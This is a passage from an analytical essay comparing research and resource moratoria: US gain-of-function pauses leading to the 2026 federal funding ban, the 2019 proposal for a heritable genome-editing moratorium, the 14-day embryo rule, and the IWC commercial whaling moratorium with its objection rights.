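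These rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace them. The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" until a new policy was ready.

Suspicion about Wuhan was enough to reopen the question because every policy on this research since 2012 had come from the executive branch, and the next president could withdraw it or easily impose another pause. Congress never wrote the 2014 funding pause or the 2017 framework into law. Wolinetz (2024), testifying to the Senate ten months before the order, described American biosafety policy as changing when new threats emerged.

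Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Others worried that it was too vague and would cover research with low risks and high potential benefits, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

### The funding ban of July 2026

The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement policy, but they took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of subjecting it to review. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes this as the first explicit prohibition.

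The ban covers research that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and that could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or evade detection, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. Earlier rules applied to listed pathogens or to pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The new definition covers any microbe or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food or materials.

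A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, may still receive funding. The researcher's institution first assesses the risks and writes a plan to reduce them. A new national review body then has about 90 days to advise whether the work falls outside the ban. For a declared emergency or a matter critical to national security, agencies can ask for a review within 30 days.

The two categories are hard to tell apart. One covers research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, and the other covers research that "could potentially" produce one. A footnote lets reviewers weigh possible medical benefits against possible harms. Depending on how much weight they give those benefits, they could approve most vaccine-related work or refuse nearly all of it. Lipsitch made a similar complaint in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a digest from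 the Society of Environmental Journalists, saying the policy might turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

The 2025 suspension remains in force alongside the ban. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) continues it until the funding agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. Only then can suspended projects go forward for review. The review body was due by 18 October. The policy contains two deadlines for the guidance, one at 120 days (17 November 2026) and another at 180 days (16 January 2027).

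Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still described the research as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. It also listed an NIH proposal for a wider biosafety policy to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines, which Fredrickson had issued fifty years earlier.

When the suspension ends, projects that the reviewers clear can resume under controls. For the others, the pause on federal funding will become a ban. Privately funded work remains legal, and the policy's drafters concede that stopping it would require legislation. However, universities that receive federal life-science funds must now report such work every year.

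### Who decided when to stop waiting

| Pause | Who set the terms | What was to end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | The researchers who did the work | A 60-day limit, then their own judgement that governments had reviewed the rules | They ended it after a year, country by country |
| October 2014 | The White House | A government decision, after advice from two outside bodies | The health department adopted a review framework, and the pause ended after three years |
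| May 2025 | The president | A new policy, then agency guidance and a review body | Still in force in mid-November 2026 |

In 2012 the researchers who had to decide when the pause would end were also losing work to it, so they had reason to end it quickly. But they also feared government action, which gave them reason to appear careful. This probably explains why the 60-day pause lasted a year.

In 2014 and 2025 the decision to end the pause passed to officials, who lost little by being late. Neither pause would lapse if they missed a deadline, so each delay prolonged it. Fouchier had anticipated such delays when he explained why his group would not wait for the US government. "It might take another one, two, three years," he said in WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, a public radio report from January 2013. "So, how long do you want us to wait?" The 2014 pause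 lasted a little over three years.

Still, unlike the researchers' own pause, the slower one produced a formal comparison of risks and benefits by people who did not depend on the experiments. A government could have obtained this comparison without leaving researchers to wait indefinitely if it had set a deadline for the assessment and decided in advance what would happen if the deadline was missed.

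### Did insiders lift the first pause too easily?

Critics can make much of their case from the researchers' own stated reasons for the pause. Fouchier and colleagues wrote that they had paused the work to explain its benefits, describe the safety measures and give governments time to review their policies. In setting the first two aims, they assumed that the work was beneficial and the measures were good enough, and they could meet both aims by publishing articles and holding meetings. None of the three aims required anyone to find that the risk was acceptable, so the pause could hardly have ended with a decision to stop for good.

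Some scientists were unconvinced at the time. One critic in the WFDD report accepted that a compelling reason for the experiments might one day appear, but had not yet seen one. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the dispute was hard to settle with evidence because the risks were difficult to calculate and scientists disagreed about the benefits.

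An essay in The New Atlantis goes further and blames the virologists for their later defeat. It argues that they treated a public question as a technical one and so lost the trust they needed when Covid arrived. It compares them with American chemists after the First World War, who defended poison gas as humane and successfully lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the treaty banning its use.

The criticism that insiders lifted the restrictions on themselves is only half right, because the forty signatories ended only their own pause and left each government's restrictions in place. Researchers in the United States could not resume federally funded work until officials agreed. By then, the World Health Organization had also issued safety recommendations, and the American government had consulted ethicists, lawyers and security experts at an international workshop in December 2012. A better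 criticism is that nobody independent had measured the risk before the researchers declared their aims met.

The essay's explanation of the later crackdown also understates the role of luck. By 2024 the experts had agreed on rules that one of their most persistent critics graded A minus. The pause still returned, more because of a pandemic of disputed origin and a presidential election than because of anything the researchers had done in January 2013.

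### What the broad wording stopped

Virologists and other microbiologists object that the new rules cover too much research. About forty projects suspended in 2025 remained on hold under the new policy, and around half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But tuberculosis researchers routinely study drug resistance, and resistance to treatment is one of the seven listed outcomes. The suspension also stopped some work on antibodies that was not directly connected to a pathogen.

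Forty projects are a small part of what the NIH funds, but the policy may do more harm by deterring researchers from proposing new studies. Huxiu quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. That intent is hard to prove, but the penalties give researchers a reason to avoid research close to what the policy restricts. If they fail to recognise and report dangerous work that arises unexpectedly, they can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern.

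The American Society for Microbiology argues that shutting down such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather see the government pay for safer facilities and better training. The policy makes allowance for essential medical products and countermeasures against biological weapons, but unlike the 2017 framework, it has no general exclusion for surveillance. Vaccine researchers also can't rely on the allowance for medical products until reviewers show how they apply it.

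The evidence that surveillance has suffered comes mainly from a separate decision. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, and that researchers consider this ban at odds with the network's mission. Collecting and handling samples carries risks, but finding a virus in a bat does not make the virus more dangerous, so a ban on looking for such viruses needs a separate justification from a ban on enhancing them.

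Lipsitch favours strict control but objects to the wording. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* argues for a more precise definition of the experiments that raise concern. Under the 2014 pause, an agency head could exempt an urgent project, which partly made up for a broad definition. Under the 2026 policy, even an emergency review can clear only work that falls outside the ban, so a mistake in the definition is harder to correct project by project.

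## Editing human embryos: a proposed pause that each country could leave

The American government could halt much of the disputed pathogen research because it funded the work. No government has similar control over heritable genome editing, which a private fertility clinic could offer in any country that did not forbid it. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists therefore proposed a pause that countries would adopt together and could later leave one at a time, on terms set in advance. Governments never adopted the proposal, but it shows clearly how a default pause with opt-outs could be designed.

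Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of a sperm, an egg or an embryo and using it to start a pregnancy. The child may carry the change throughout the body and pass it on to their own children. Ordinary gene therapy treats cells in a patient, such as blood stem cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the change. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) mentions trials of such therapies in South Africa for haemophilia and for hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder.

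### Safety, need and principle

Most editing relies on CRISPR, which guides an enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen place. The enzyme may also cut in the wrong place, or change only some of an embryo's cells. Doctors can test a few cells before implanting an embryo, but they can't test them all without destroying it.

Base editing, a newer method, swaps one DNA letter for another without cutting both strands. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that researchers have now tried it in human embryos. The technique fixed some mutations and created others, according to the headline of a Chemical & Engineering News article listed by the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2026).

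Most couples who might pass on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing embryos would mainly help the rare couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease.

Other objections would remain even if editing were perfectly safe. Marcy Darnovsky, who runs the watchdog group Center for Genetics and Society, fears a world of "genetic-haves" whose parents could afford upgrades, and others who are treated as inferior. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, usually opposed moratoria but supported this one, partly because of what he called the philosophical and theological consequences of rewriting our own instruction book. Both spoke to NPR for WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies*. Such objections make the pause partly a principled-conflict moratorium.

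### From the 2015 summit to He Jiankui

In 2015 Chinese researchers announced that they had used CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* recounts that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on editing the human germline that year. Leading scientists also proposed something close to a moratorium. In December a summit in Washington concluded that heritable editing would be "irresponsible" until scientists knew more about its risks and benefits and there was "broad societal consensus".

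Expert bodies then became more open to heritable editing. In 2017 the American national academies said trials might one day be acceptable, for compelling medical reasons and under strict oversight. According to the German Ethics Council, cited in *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, experts had moved from calling heritable editing impermissible while its risks were unknown to calling it permissible once those risks were known. Neither position allowed anyone to go ahead yet, but the second made it sound as though only technical work remained.

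In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to keep a father's HIV from infecting his child, so the girls had no medical need for the experiment. At least half a dozen scientists knew what He Jiankui was planning or had already done and kept it confidential at his request, according to *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019). A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019.

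### The terms of the 2019 proposal

*Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* appeared in *Nature* four months after the announcement. Eric Lander, who headed the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre in Massachusetts, wrote it with 17 colleagues, including CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier. Paul Berg also signed it, although he had objected to calling the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA a moratorium.

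Getz and Dellaire (2019) explain in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* that the proposed pause would cover only implanting edited embryos and creating children from edited sperm or eggs. Laboratory research could continue, and so could gene therapy that did not affect future generations.

Governments would voluntarily pledge not to allow any such use for a fixed period, and the group suggested that five years "might be appropriate". During that time, countries would debate the subject and build an international framework, perhaps with a coordinating body under the World Health Organization (WHO).

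After that each country could go its own way. It could continue the pause, ban heritable editing for good, or allow a particular use once it had taken three steps:

1. It would give public notice of the plan and consult other countries about whether it was wise. The group suggested two years for this.
2. It would evaluate the proposed use openly and find it justified.
3. It would establish that there was broad agreement within the country that the use was appropriate.

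If governments had made the pledge on the day of publication, a government that gave notice as soon as the five years were up could have approved its first use in March 2026.

The pause would have remained the default after the fixed period, because a country that did nothing would still have been bound by its pledge. Each opt-out would have covered only one inherited disease, so a country would have had to repeat the three steps for the next.

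Other countries could comment on a plan but not veto it. They had some claim to be heard, since couples can travel for treatment and edited children can grow up to have families abroad. Only the two-year consultation took account of these effects on other countries. The country that wanted to proceed would judge for itself whether it had met the other two conditions. Outsiders could easily check whether it had given notice, but "broad societal consensus" is much harder to verify. Lander accepted that nobody could force a country to comply, but told Cohen, "You can enforce by international opprobrium."

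Some countries would also have had to change their own laws. In Australia, researchers already faced up to 15 years in prison for making heritable changes to a human cell's genome. According to an article on Medical Xpress (2019), the country could easily have joined the five-year freeze, but would have had to revise its law before using the opt-out.

### Objections and replies

Almost nobody in the debate thought that anyone should be making edited babies in 2019. They disagreed about whether a moratorium would help.

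David Baltimore, who had organised Asilomar with Berg and chaired the 2015 summit, saw no need for a moratorium. He agreed that editing was not yet safe or medically justified, but hoped that it would eventually spare people from disease. He complained that the proposal had turned the issue into "one of semantics". The geneticist Helen O'Neill argued that national laws already amounted to a global ban. Lander largely agreed with her. "Admit that we have a moratorium and embrace the M-word," he said, because he wanted people to discuss what should come next.

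O'Neill overstated how complete the existing ban was. WHYY reports that about 30 countries had prohibitions and many others had none. *Germline genome editing* (Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 18 countries, which found that most banned clinical use, but that some bans had exceptions and other rules were too vague to show what was allowed. In the United States, a clause in an annual spending law had stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications since 2015, but the clause lapses unless Congress renews it.

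George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, asked how long a moratorium should last and who would decide to lift it. The proposal had already suggested about five years and left that decision to each country. He also worried that calling for a moratorium would encourage legislators to pass stricter laws, and the proposal had no safeguard against that.

Critics quoted by BioNews doubted that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui, who worked in secret and ignored a clear scientific consensus. The bioethicist Ben Hurlbut thought that clearer statements from the academies might have prevented the experiment. Nobody can know who was right, but a moratorium might have had more effect on the scientists who knew about the plan. Under a public notice rule, they would have known that a secret pregnancy was a breach, whatever they thought of its merits. They would also have needed somewhere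 to report it, and a *Nature* editorial published with the proposal suggested creating a way for scientists to flag dangerous research.

Jennifer Doudna, who helped to develop CRISPR, feared that a moratorium would drive researchers into hiding. That is a serious concern about a ban on research, but the proposal would not have restricted laboratory research.

The leaders of the American academies and Britain's Royal Society preferred a regulatory pathway, a set of standards that a proposed use would have to meet. In the Royal Society's *Statement on call for moratorium on clinical uses of heritable genome editing* (2019), they said they shared the group's concerns and announced an international commission to write the standards, but they did not endorse the moratorium. The two approaches were compatible, because countries could have used the five years to agree on standards. But only the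 pledge would have committed countries to waiting if the standards were late or nobody accepted them.

BioCentury's *Why the international community should fund, coordinate labs for safe use* (2019) criticised both camps because, despite the summits and position papers, nobody had put significant money into working out when heritable editing could be safe. This was a gap in the proposal, because a five-year pause would not have answered the safety question unless someone paid for the research.

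Kaan and colleagues made the most detailed case against a moratorium. They argued that researchers could move to countries with looser rules, and that laws written too early would be hard to revise. They also thought a halt would delay agreement on rules, although the 2019 group wanted a pause largely to make time to reach one. Kaan and colleagues preferred an "informed adaptive consensus" that scientists and others in the field would keep updating. Journals, funders, universities, fertility clinics and biotechnology companies would enforce it by refusing to publish, pay for or offer work that fell outside it. But a company founded to edit embryos has little reason to refuse such work, and if it has private investors, it may not need a journal or a public funder.

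### The pause that people thought existed

Several accounts made the proposal or its background sound stricter than they were. Time reported that researchers and nations would suspend "studies" on editing eggs, sperm and embryos, but the proposal explicitly exempted laboratory studies. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* says the 2015 summit's organisers stated that heritable editing should be prohibited for the time being, but the word they used was "irresponsible". *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, which argues for looser limits, says that He Jiankui's experiment led to a five-year international moratorium. It replies to an earlier paper whose authors thought the moratorium was about to expire.

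The proposed five-year moratorium was never in force, and its end would not have given anyone permission to proceed. Someone who mistakenly believes that it began in 2019 may conclude that the restriction has ended.

### What followed

The academies' commission said in its September 2020 report that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones, which it said they could not yet do. Any country considering the technique should first hold an "extensive societal dialogue" (quoted in *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing*). It advised limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with few or no other options. This advice was close to the 2019 proposal in practice, but it made the wait depend on a scientific finding and set no minimum period.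 In March 2023, the organisers of the third international summit, in London, declared that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

In May 2025 ISCT, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies in the field, called for a ten-year global moratorium, twice the length suggested in 2019. They argued that there was too little evidence of safety, that rapid advances in other treatments left few uses for heritable editing, and that there was no global ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). BioNews notes that the statement has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures.

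These groups were asking other people to stop, since their own members mostly develop treatments for existing patients. A scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in those treatments. Their scientific reasons may still be right, but they had less to lose from a ten-year wait than a company that planned to edit embryos.

Such companies now exist. In November 2025 the three organisations repeated their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing news reports of commercial efforts to make heritable editing seem normal. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes one of these companies, Origin Genomics in New York, which Cathy Tie founded and leads. It wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The 2019 proposal would have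 allowed the company's laboratory tests from the start and stopped it only when it tried to begin a pregnancy.

Some governments have tightened their restrictions. China amended its criminal code to punish people who implant edited human embryos, which BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* describes as a response to the He Jiankui scandal. Japan already had guidelines against implantation, but they carried no penalties. The Japan Science and Technology Agency reported that an expert panel had decided only a law would make them effective. Japan's parliament passed one on 17 July 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited “Designer Babies”* (2026). Anyone who implants a genome-edited fertilised egg in a human or animal womb faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both.

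Daley's fear of stricter laws has therefore partly come true, though He Jiankui's experiment probably did more to cause them than the call for a moratorium did. Both countries would now have to change a criminal law before they could permit heritable editing. Their bans are narrow enough to allow laboratory research. To prepare for the new law, Japan's science ministry proposed revising five sets of guidelines on embryo and stem-cell research and abolishing a sixth, and invited comments until 30 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *ゲノム編集胚の規制法施行に向け、ヒト胚・ES細胞など5指針を改正し1指針を廃止 11月30日まで意見募集* (2026).

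South Africa came closer to the kind of national debate the 2019 group had in mind. Its research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines. Scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected and asked for wider consultation, and the council withdrew the section in 2025. A national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026 began a longer consultation on whether to allow heritable editing and for what purposes.

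That month two bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called in the medical journal *JAMA* for standards backed by credible international oversight, as *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports. The 2019 group had hoped for an international framework within about five years, but more than seven years later experts were still asking for enforceable rules.

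### How the 14-day limit was loosened

Embryo researchers have also worked under a much older rule against growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A British government committee recommended the limit in 1984, Parliament made it law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's head-to-tail axis, appears at around 14 days, and soon afterwards an embryo can no longer split into twins.

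For decades the limit barely restricted research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit.

Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research took growth beyond 14 days off its list of prohibited activities. Its guidelines are not law, but many funders and journals follow them. The society's reason was that culture methods were improving and that research on this stage could help explain infertility, miscarriage and congenital disorders. It set no new limit, but asked national academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussions. It said that a specialised review could consider individual projects where there was broad public support and the law allowed them.

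These conditions resemble the opt-out in the 2019 proposal, since both call for national debate and expert review before any work begins. The same guidelines kept heritable editing among the activities researchers should not yet attempt. Risk explains part of the difference, since an embryo that stays in a dish will not become a child with an altered genome. But the society's members also had more to gain from a longer limit, because the existing one was blocking research that some of them wanted to do.

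The change in the guidelines did not permit anything new in countries with a legal limit. The Dutch health council in 2023 and Britain's fertility regulator in 2024 recommended extending the limit to 28 days, which would require their parliaments to change the law.

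## Commercial whaling: a standing pause with a formal right to object

The moratorium on commercial whaling is unusual because any member government could lawfully refuse to take part. This opt-out has existed alongside the moratorium since 1986, and Norway still hunts whales under it. The embryo-editing proposal of 2019 also described opt-outs, but no country ever used them. The whaling moratorium has also stayed in force long after scientists found that some whale populations could withstand hunting.

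### How the commission makes its rules

Fifteen whaling nations signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* in 1946, after fleets had overfished one species after another. The treaty was meant to conserve whales so that the industry could develop in an orderly way. It set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which each member has one vote. A simple majority can pass a resolution, but catch limits and other binding rules are in an annex called the Schedule, which can be changed only by three-quarters of the members who vote.

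Members then have 90 days to object. The first objection delays the change for everyone by at least another 90 days, so a government that was willing to accept a limit can reconsider after a competitor refuses it. After that, the change binds every member except the objectors, who stay exempt without having to meet any conditions until they withdraw their objections.

The treaty gives members two other ways to avoid the pause. A government can license its citizens to kill as many whales for scientific research as it thinks fit. A member can also leave the treaty on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January.

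### The vote of 1982

Through the 1960s the commission ignored its Scientific Committee and set catch limits too high. Whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in that decade, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024).

The commission later adopted a more careful system, which is still in the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2019). Scientists estimate the population size at which a stock can sustain the largest yearly catch. Whalers could take up to 90 percent of that catch from a stock at that level, half as much from a stock 5 percent below it, and nothing from a stock more than 10 percent below it.

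This system depended on population figures that were often uncertain, and public opinion was turning against whaling altogether. A United Nations conference recommended a ten-year moratorium in 1972. Governments that opposed whaling joined the commission, which had 37 members by 1982. Herzog and Parson report that 25 of them voted that year to stop commercial whaling, seven voted against and five abstained. The proposal passed by one vote, since it needed 24 of the 32 votes cast.

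The new paragraph, 10(e), overrode the stock-by-stock rules and set commercial catch limits for all stocks at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season on the high seas and the 1986 coastal season. The commission promised to keep the decision under review, "based upon the best scientific advice", and by 1990 at the latest to assess its effects on whale stocks and "consider modification".

The paragraph provided for a review but did not specify what finding would end the pause. If members could not agree in 1990, the limits would stay at zero. Ending the moratorium, like starting it, required three-quarters of the votes, so opponents of whaling could keep it going with slightly more than a quarter.

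### Who refused, and who left

Four governments objected in time. Iceland did not, and later found another way out.

| Country | Its response to the moratorium | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Objected and never withdrew the objection | Resumed commercial whaling in 1993 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | Objected and never withdrew the objection | Remains exempt, but no longer hunts commercially |
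| Peru | Objected, then withdrew the objection in July 1983 | Accepted the pause |
| Japan | Objected, then withdrew its objections in stages in 1987 and 1988 | Hunted under research permits and left the commission in 2019 |
| Iceland | Did not object; left in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation | Resumed commercial whaling in 2006 |

Norway needed two objections to hunt legally, one to the moratorium and one to a 1985 decision by the commission. That decision classified the minke whales of the north-east Atlantic as too depleted to hunt, which would have stopped Norwegian whalers even without the moratorium. The International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 1998* (1998) lists both objections as the legal basis for Norway's hunt.

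Japan gave up its objection under American pressure. If a country undermined the commission's rules, the United States could cut that country's fishing quota in American waters. In 1984 Japan agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988 if the United States did not impose those cuts, and the US Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1986.

Japan then issued research permits and killed thousands more whales under them. Each government decides how many whales its own permits cover, so the permits worked more like an opt-out than an exemption granted by the commission. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that the scientific aims of Japan's Antarctic programme did not justify the number of whales killed. Japan announced a new Antarctic programme the following year.

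In 2018 Japan asked the commission to allow commercial whaling again, and the commission refused. That December Japan announced that it would leave, just in time for the treaty's January deadline. The Greek news site Proto Thema quoted government spokesman Yoshihide Suga as saying that commercial whaling would resume the next July in Japan's own waters and not in the Antarctic.

Iceland's reservation was in effect a late objection, and members disagreed about whether the treaty allowed it. They accepted Iceland back by 19 votes to 18, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002). Eighteen governments formally objected to the reservation.

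Unlike Norway's objection, Iceland's reservation came with conditions that Iceland wrote itself. Iceland promised not to authorise commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while the commission was making progress on a scheme to inspect whaling. It also promised never to authorise it without a sound scientific basis and effective enforcement. The inspection talks had stalled by 2006, and Iceland resumed whaling that year.

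### The catch method that the commission never used

The scientific work promised in 1982 went fairly well. In 1990 the Scientific Committee reported that some stocks could sustain hunting under quotas. Members refused to lift the pause until they had new procedures to make sure whalers kept to the limits, and the committee's chair resigned in protest.

Whaling countries sought limited exceptions to the pause. At the commission's 1993 meeting, Norway proposed a separate category for small coastal hunts, and Japan requested an emergency allocation of minke whales (Los Angeles Times, *Whaling Nations Try to Chip Away at International Commission Ban*). The commission kept the limits at zero, but Norway announced at the same meeting that it would resume whaling with a quota of 296 minke whales (EBSCO, *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*).

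In 1994 the commission accepted the Scientific Committee's Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating how many whales hunters can safely take from each population. It uses catch records and population estimates, and allows smaller catches when those estimates are uncertain. That year *Whales for missiles*, an article in the animal-welfare newspaper *Animal People*, said the moratorium might end within a year.

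The pause did not end, because members would not use the method without a system of inspectors and observers to enforce it. They had some reason to want one, since under the existing rules the government responsible for a factory ship appointed and paid the ship's inspectors. In 2007 the commission recognised that the negotiators had reached an impasse.

The difficulty of inspecting ships can't fully explain thirteen years without a result, because the commission wrote a workable rule for aboriginal hunters. Aboriginal communities in Greenland, Alaska, Russia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines may hunt for their own use under separate limits. In 2018 members agreed to extend those limits every six years if scientists advised that the catch would not harm the stock, the government concerned asked for no increase or other change, and the hunt continued as before. The first renewal, in 2024,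 passed without debate. Members could probably agree on this rule because these hunts are small and much less controversial than commercial whaling.

### From managing whaling to ending it

The countries that voted for the moratorium in 1982 had several reasons. Some whale species were close to extinction, the population figures were unreliable, and many people thought that killing whales was cruel. Better science could resolve the first two concerns for a particular stock, but it could not show that killing whales was acceptable. So when the Scientific Committee reported in 1990 that some stocks could support a hunt, its finding removed only part of the case for the moratorium.

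Whaling countries regarded the refusal to lift the pause as a breach of the original agreement. In 2001, Japan's delegate said in *Opening Statement Of Japans Minoru Morimoto To IWC* that his country could not accept other members "denying us the right to sustainably utilize abundant marine resources". The treaty partly supported his position, since it requires catch rules to be based on scientific findings and to take account of the whaling industry's interests.

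But the treaty does not oblige any government to vote for a catch, and the 1982 paragraph promised only that members would consider one. By the time the science was ready, many members opposed whaling in principle. Australia, for example, rejects all commercial whaling, however large the stock, and its Minister for Foreign Affairs repeated this position in *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling*.

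Whaling countries were also partly to blame for the deadlock. In 2010 members tried to negotiate a compromise over the moratorium, research permits and catch limits. Japan said a main obstacle was the demand that it end its Antarctic hunt. Nine years later, after leaving the commission, Japan ended that hunt of its own accord.

The three-quarters rule kept the moratorium in place even when its opponents held a majority. In 2006 they passed, by 33 votes to 32, a declaration that the pause was "no longer necessary", according to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*. Changing the catch limits would have required 49 of those 65 votes.

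The same rule has frustrated opponents of whaling. A proposal for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed by a single vote in 2024 (Kämmerer 2026, *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*). At the same meeting, members passed a resolution supporting the moratorium by 37 votes to 12 (Environmental Investigation Agency, *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*). That is just over three-quarters, so the supporters had only just enough votes to adopt the moratorium again. To lift it, the 12 opponents would have had to persuade about two-thirds of the supporters.

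The latest attempt to open a path back to commercial whaling failed in October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries had proposed a programme for the "sustainable use" of whales. Grenada, which had not sponsored the proposal, withdrew it on the last day of the commission's meeting in Hobart, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). The sanctuary proposal also failed again.

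### Did the right to object weaken the pause?

Catches fell most steeply before the moratorium began. They dropped from nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s to 6,718 in 1986, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. Whalers had depleted many stocks, and demand for whale products had declined. Some whalers may also have cut back between the vote and the start of the pause, so the moratorium may have contributed to the low figure in 1986.

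By 2023 the reported total had fallen to 1,213 whales. Of these, 550 were killed under objections or reservations or in breach of the rules, and countries outside the commission killed another 294. Most of the remaining 369 were presumably subsistence catches.

Whaling has continued under the opt-outs and other legal exceptions, but on a much smaller scale than in the 1960s. *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024. Whalers killed more than that in a single typical year of the 1960s.

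The moratorium is only part of the reason commercial whaling is limited, since whalers also have few customers. ORCA's *Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota* puts Norway's latest quota at 1,641 minke whales, more than five times the 1993 quota. Whalers killed 418, about a quarter of the latest quota, according to Tageblatt's *Mehr als 400 Zwergwale in Norwegen getötet* (2026). In 2014 they killed 736. A campaigner quoted by The Local said the appetite for whale meat was dwindling in both Norway and Iceland.

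If demand had stayed strong, whales would have had little protection under Norway's objection. The Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigns against whaling, says Norway has gradually dropped its own monitoring and the International Whaling Commission's scientific requirements for setting quotas. Whales cross borders, so other countries have an interest in them, but those countries have no vote on how many Norway kills, and the commission can only protest. In *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), the commission complained that Norway had raised its quota again despite three earlier resolutions asking it to stop.

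A better design would have let governments object only if they followed the commission's method for setting catch limits and accepted outside inspectors. The commission could not have imposed those terms in 1982, because the treaty already gave every member an unconditional right to object and the method did not yet exist.

Some evidence suggests that the right to object kept members in the commission. Norway kept its objection and never left. Japan and Iceland had no objection in force when they left, and Iceland came back only with a reservation that served the same purpose. Three countries are too few to prove this, and even Norway joined Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands in a separate whaling organisation in 1992. But a moratorium without an opt-out would probably have driven Norway out too.

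The right to object also meant that the minority did not need a veto. The seven governments that voted against the whaling moratorium could exempt only themselves, whereas two members of the World Trade Organization could end the pause on digital duties for everyone by refusing to renew it. Without the right to object, the whaling nations might never have accepted majority decisions about their fleets in 1946.

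Leaving the commission sometimes restrained whalers at least as much as membership did. Japan hunted in the Antarctic under research permits while it was a member, and stopped hunting there when it left. Australia welcomed the end of Japan's Antarctic hunting but urged it to rejoin. Japan lost its vote by leaving, though it promised to keep cooperating as an observer.

Iceland may end its hunt through domestic law. In 2026 its whaling company planned to hunt fin whales again after two seasons without a hunt, according to ORCA's *Whaling's unwelcome return*. The government intends to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling (AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026)). A ban would leave Norway, which is a member of the commission, and Japan, which is not, as the only countries still hunting whales commercially.

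## Genetically modified crops: Europe's stalled approvals, Swiss extensions and Australian state bans

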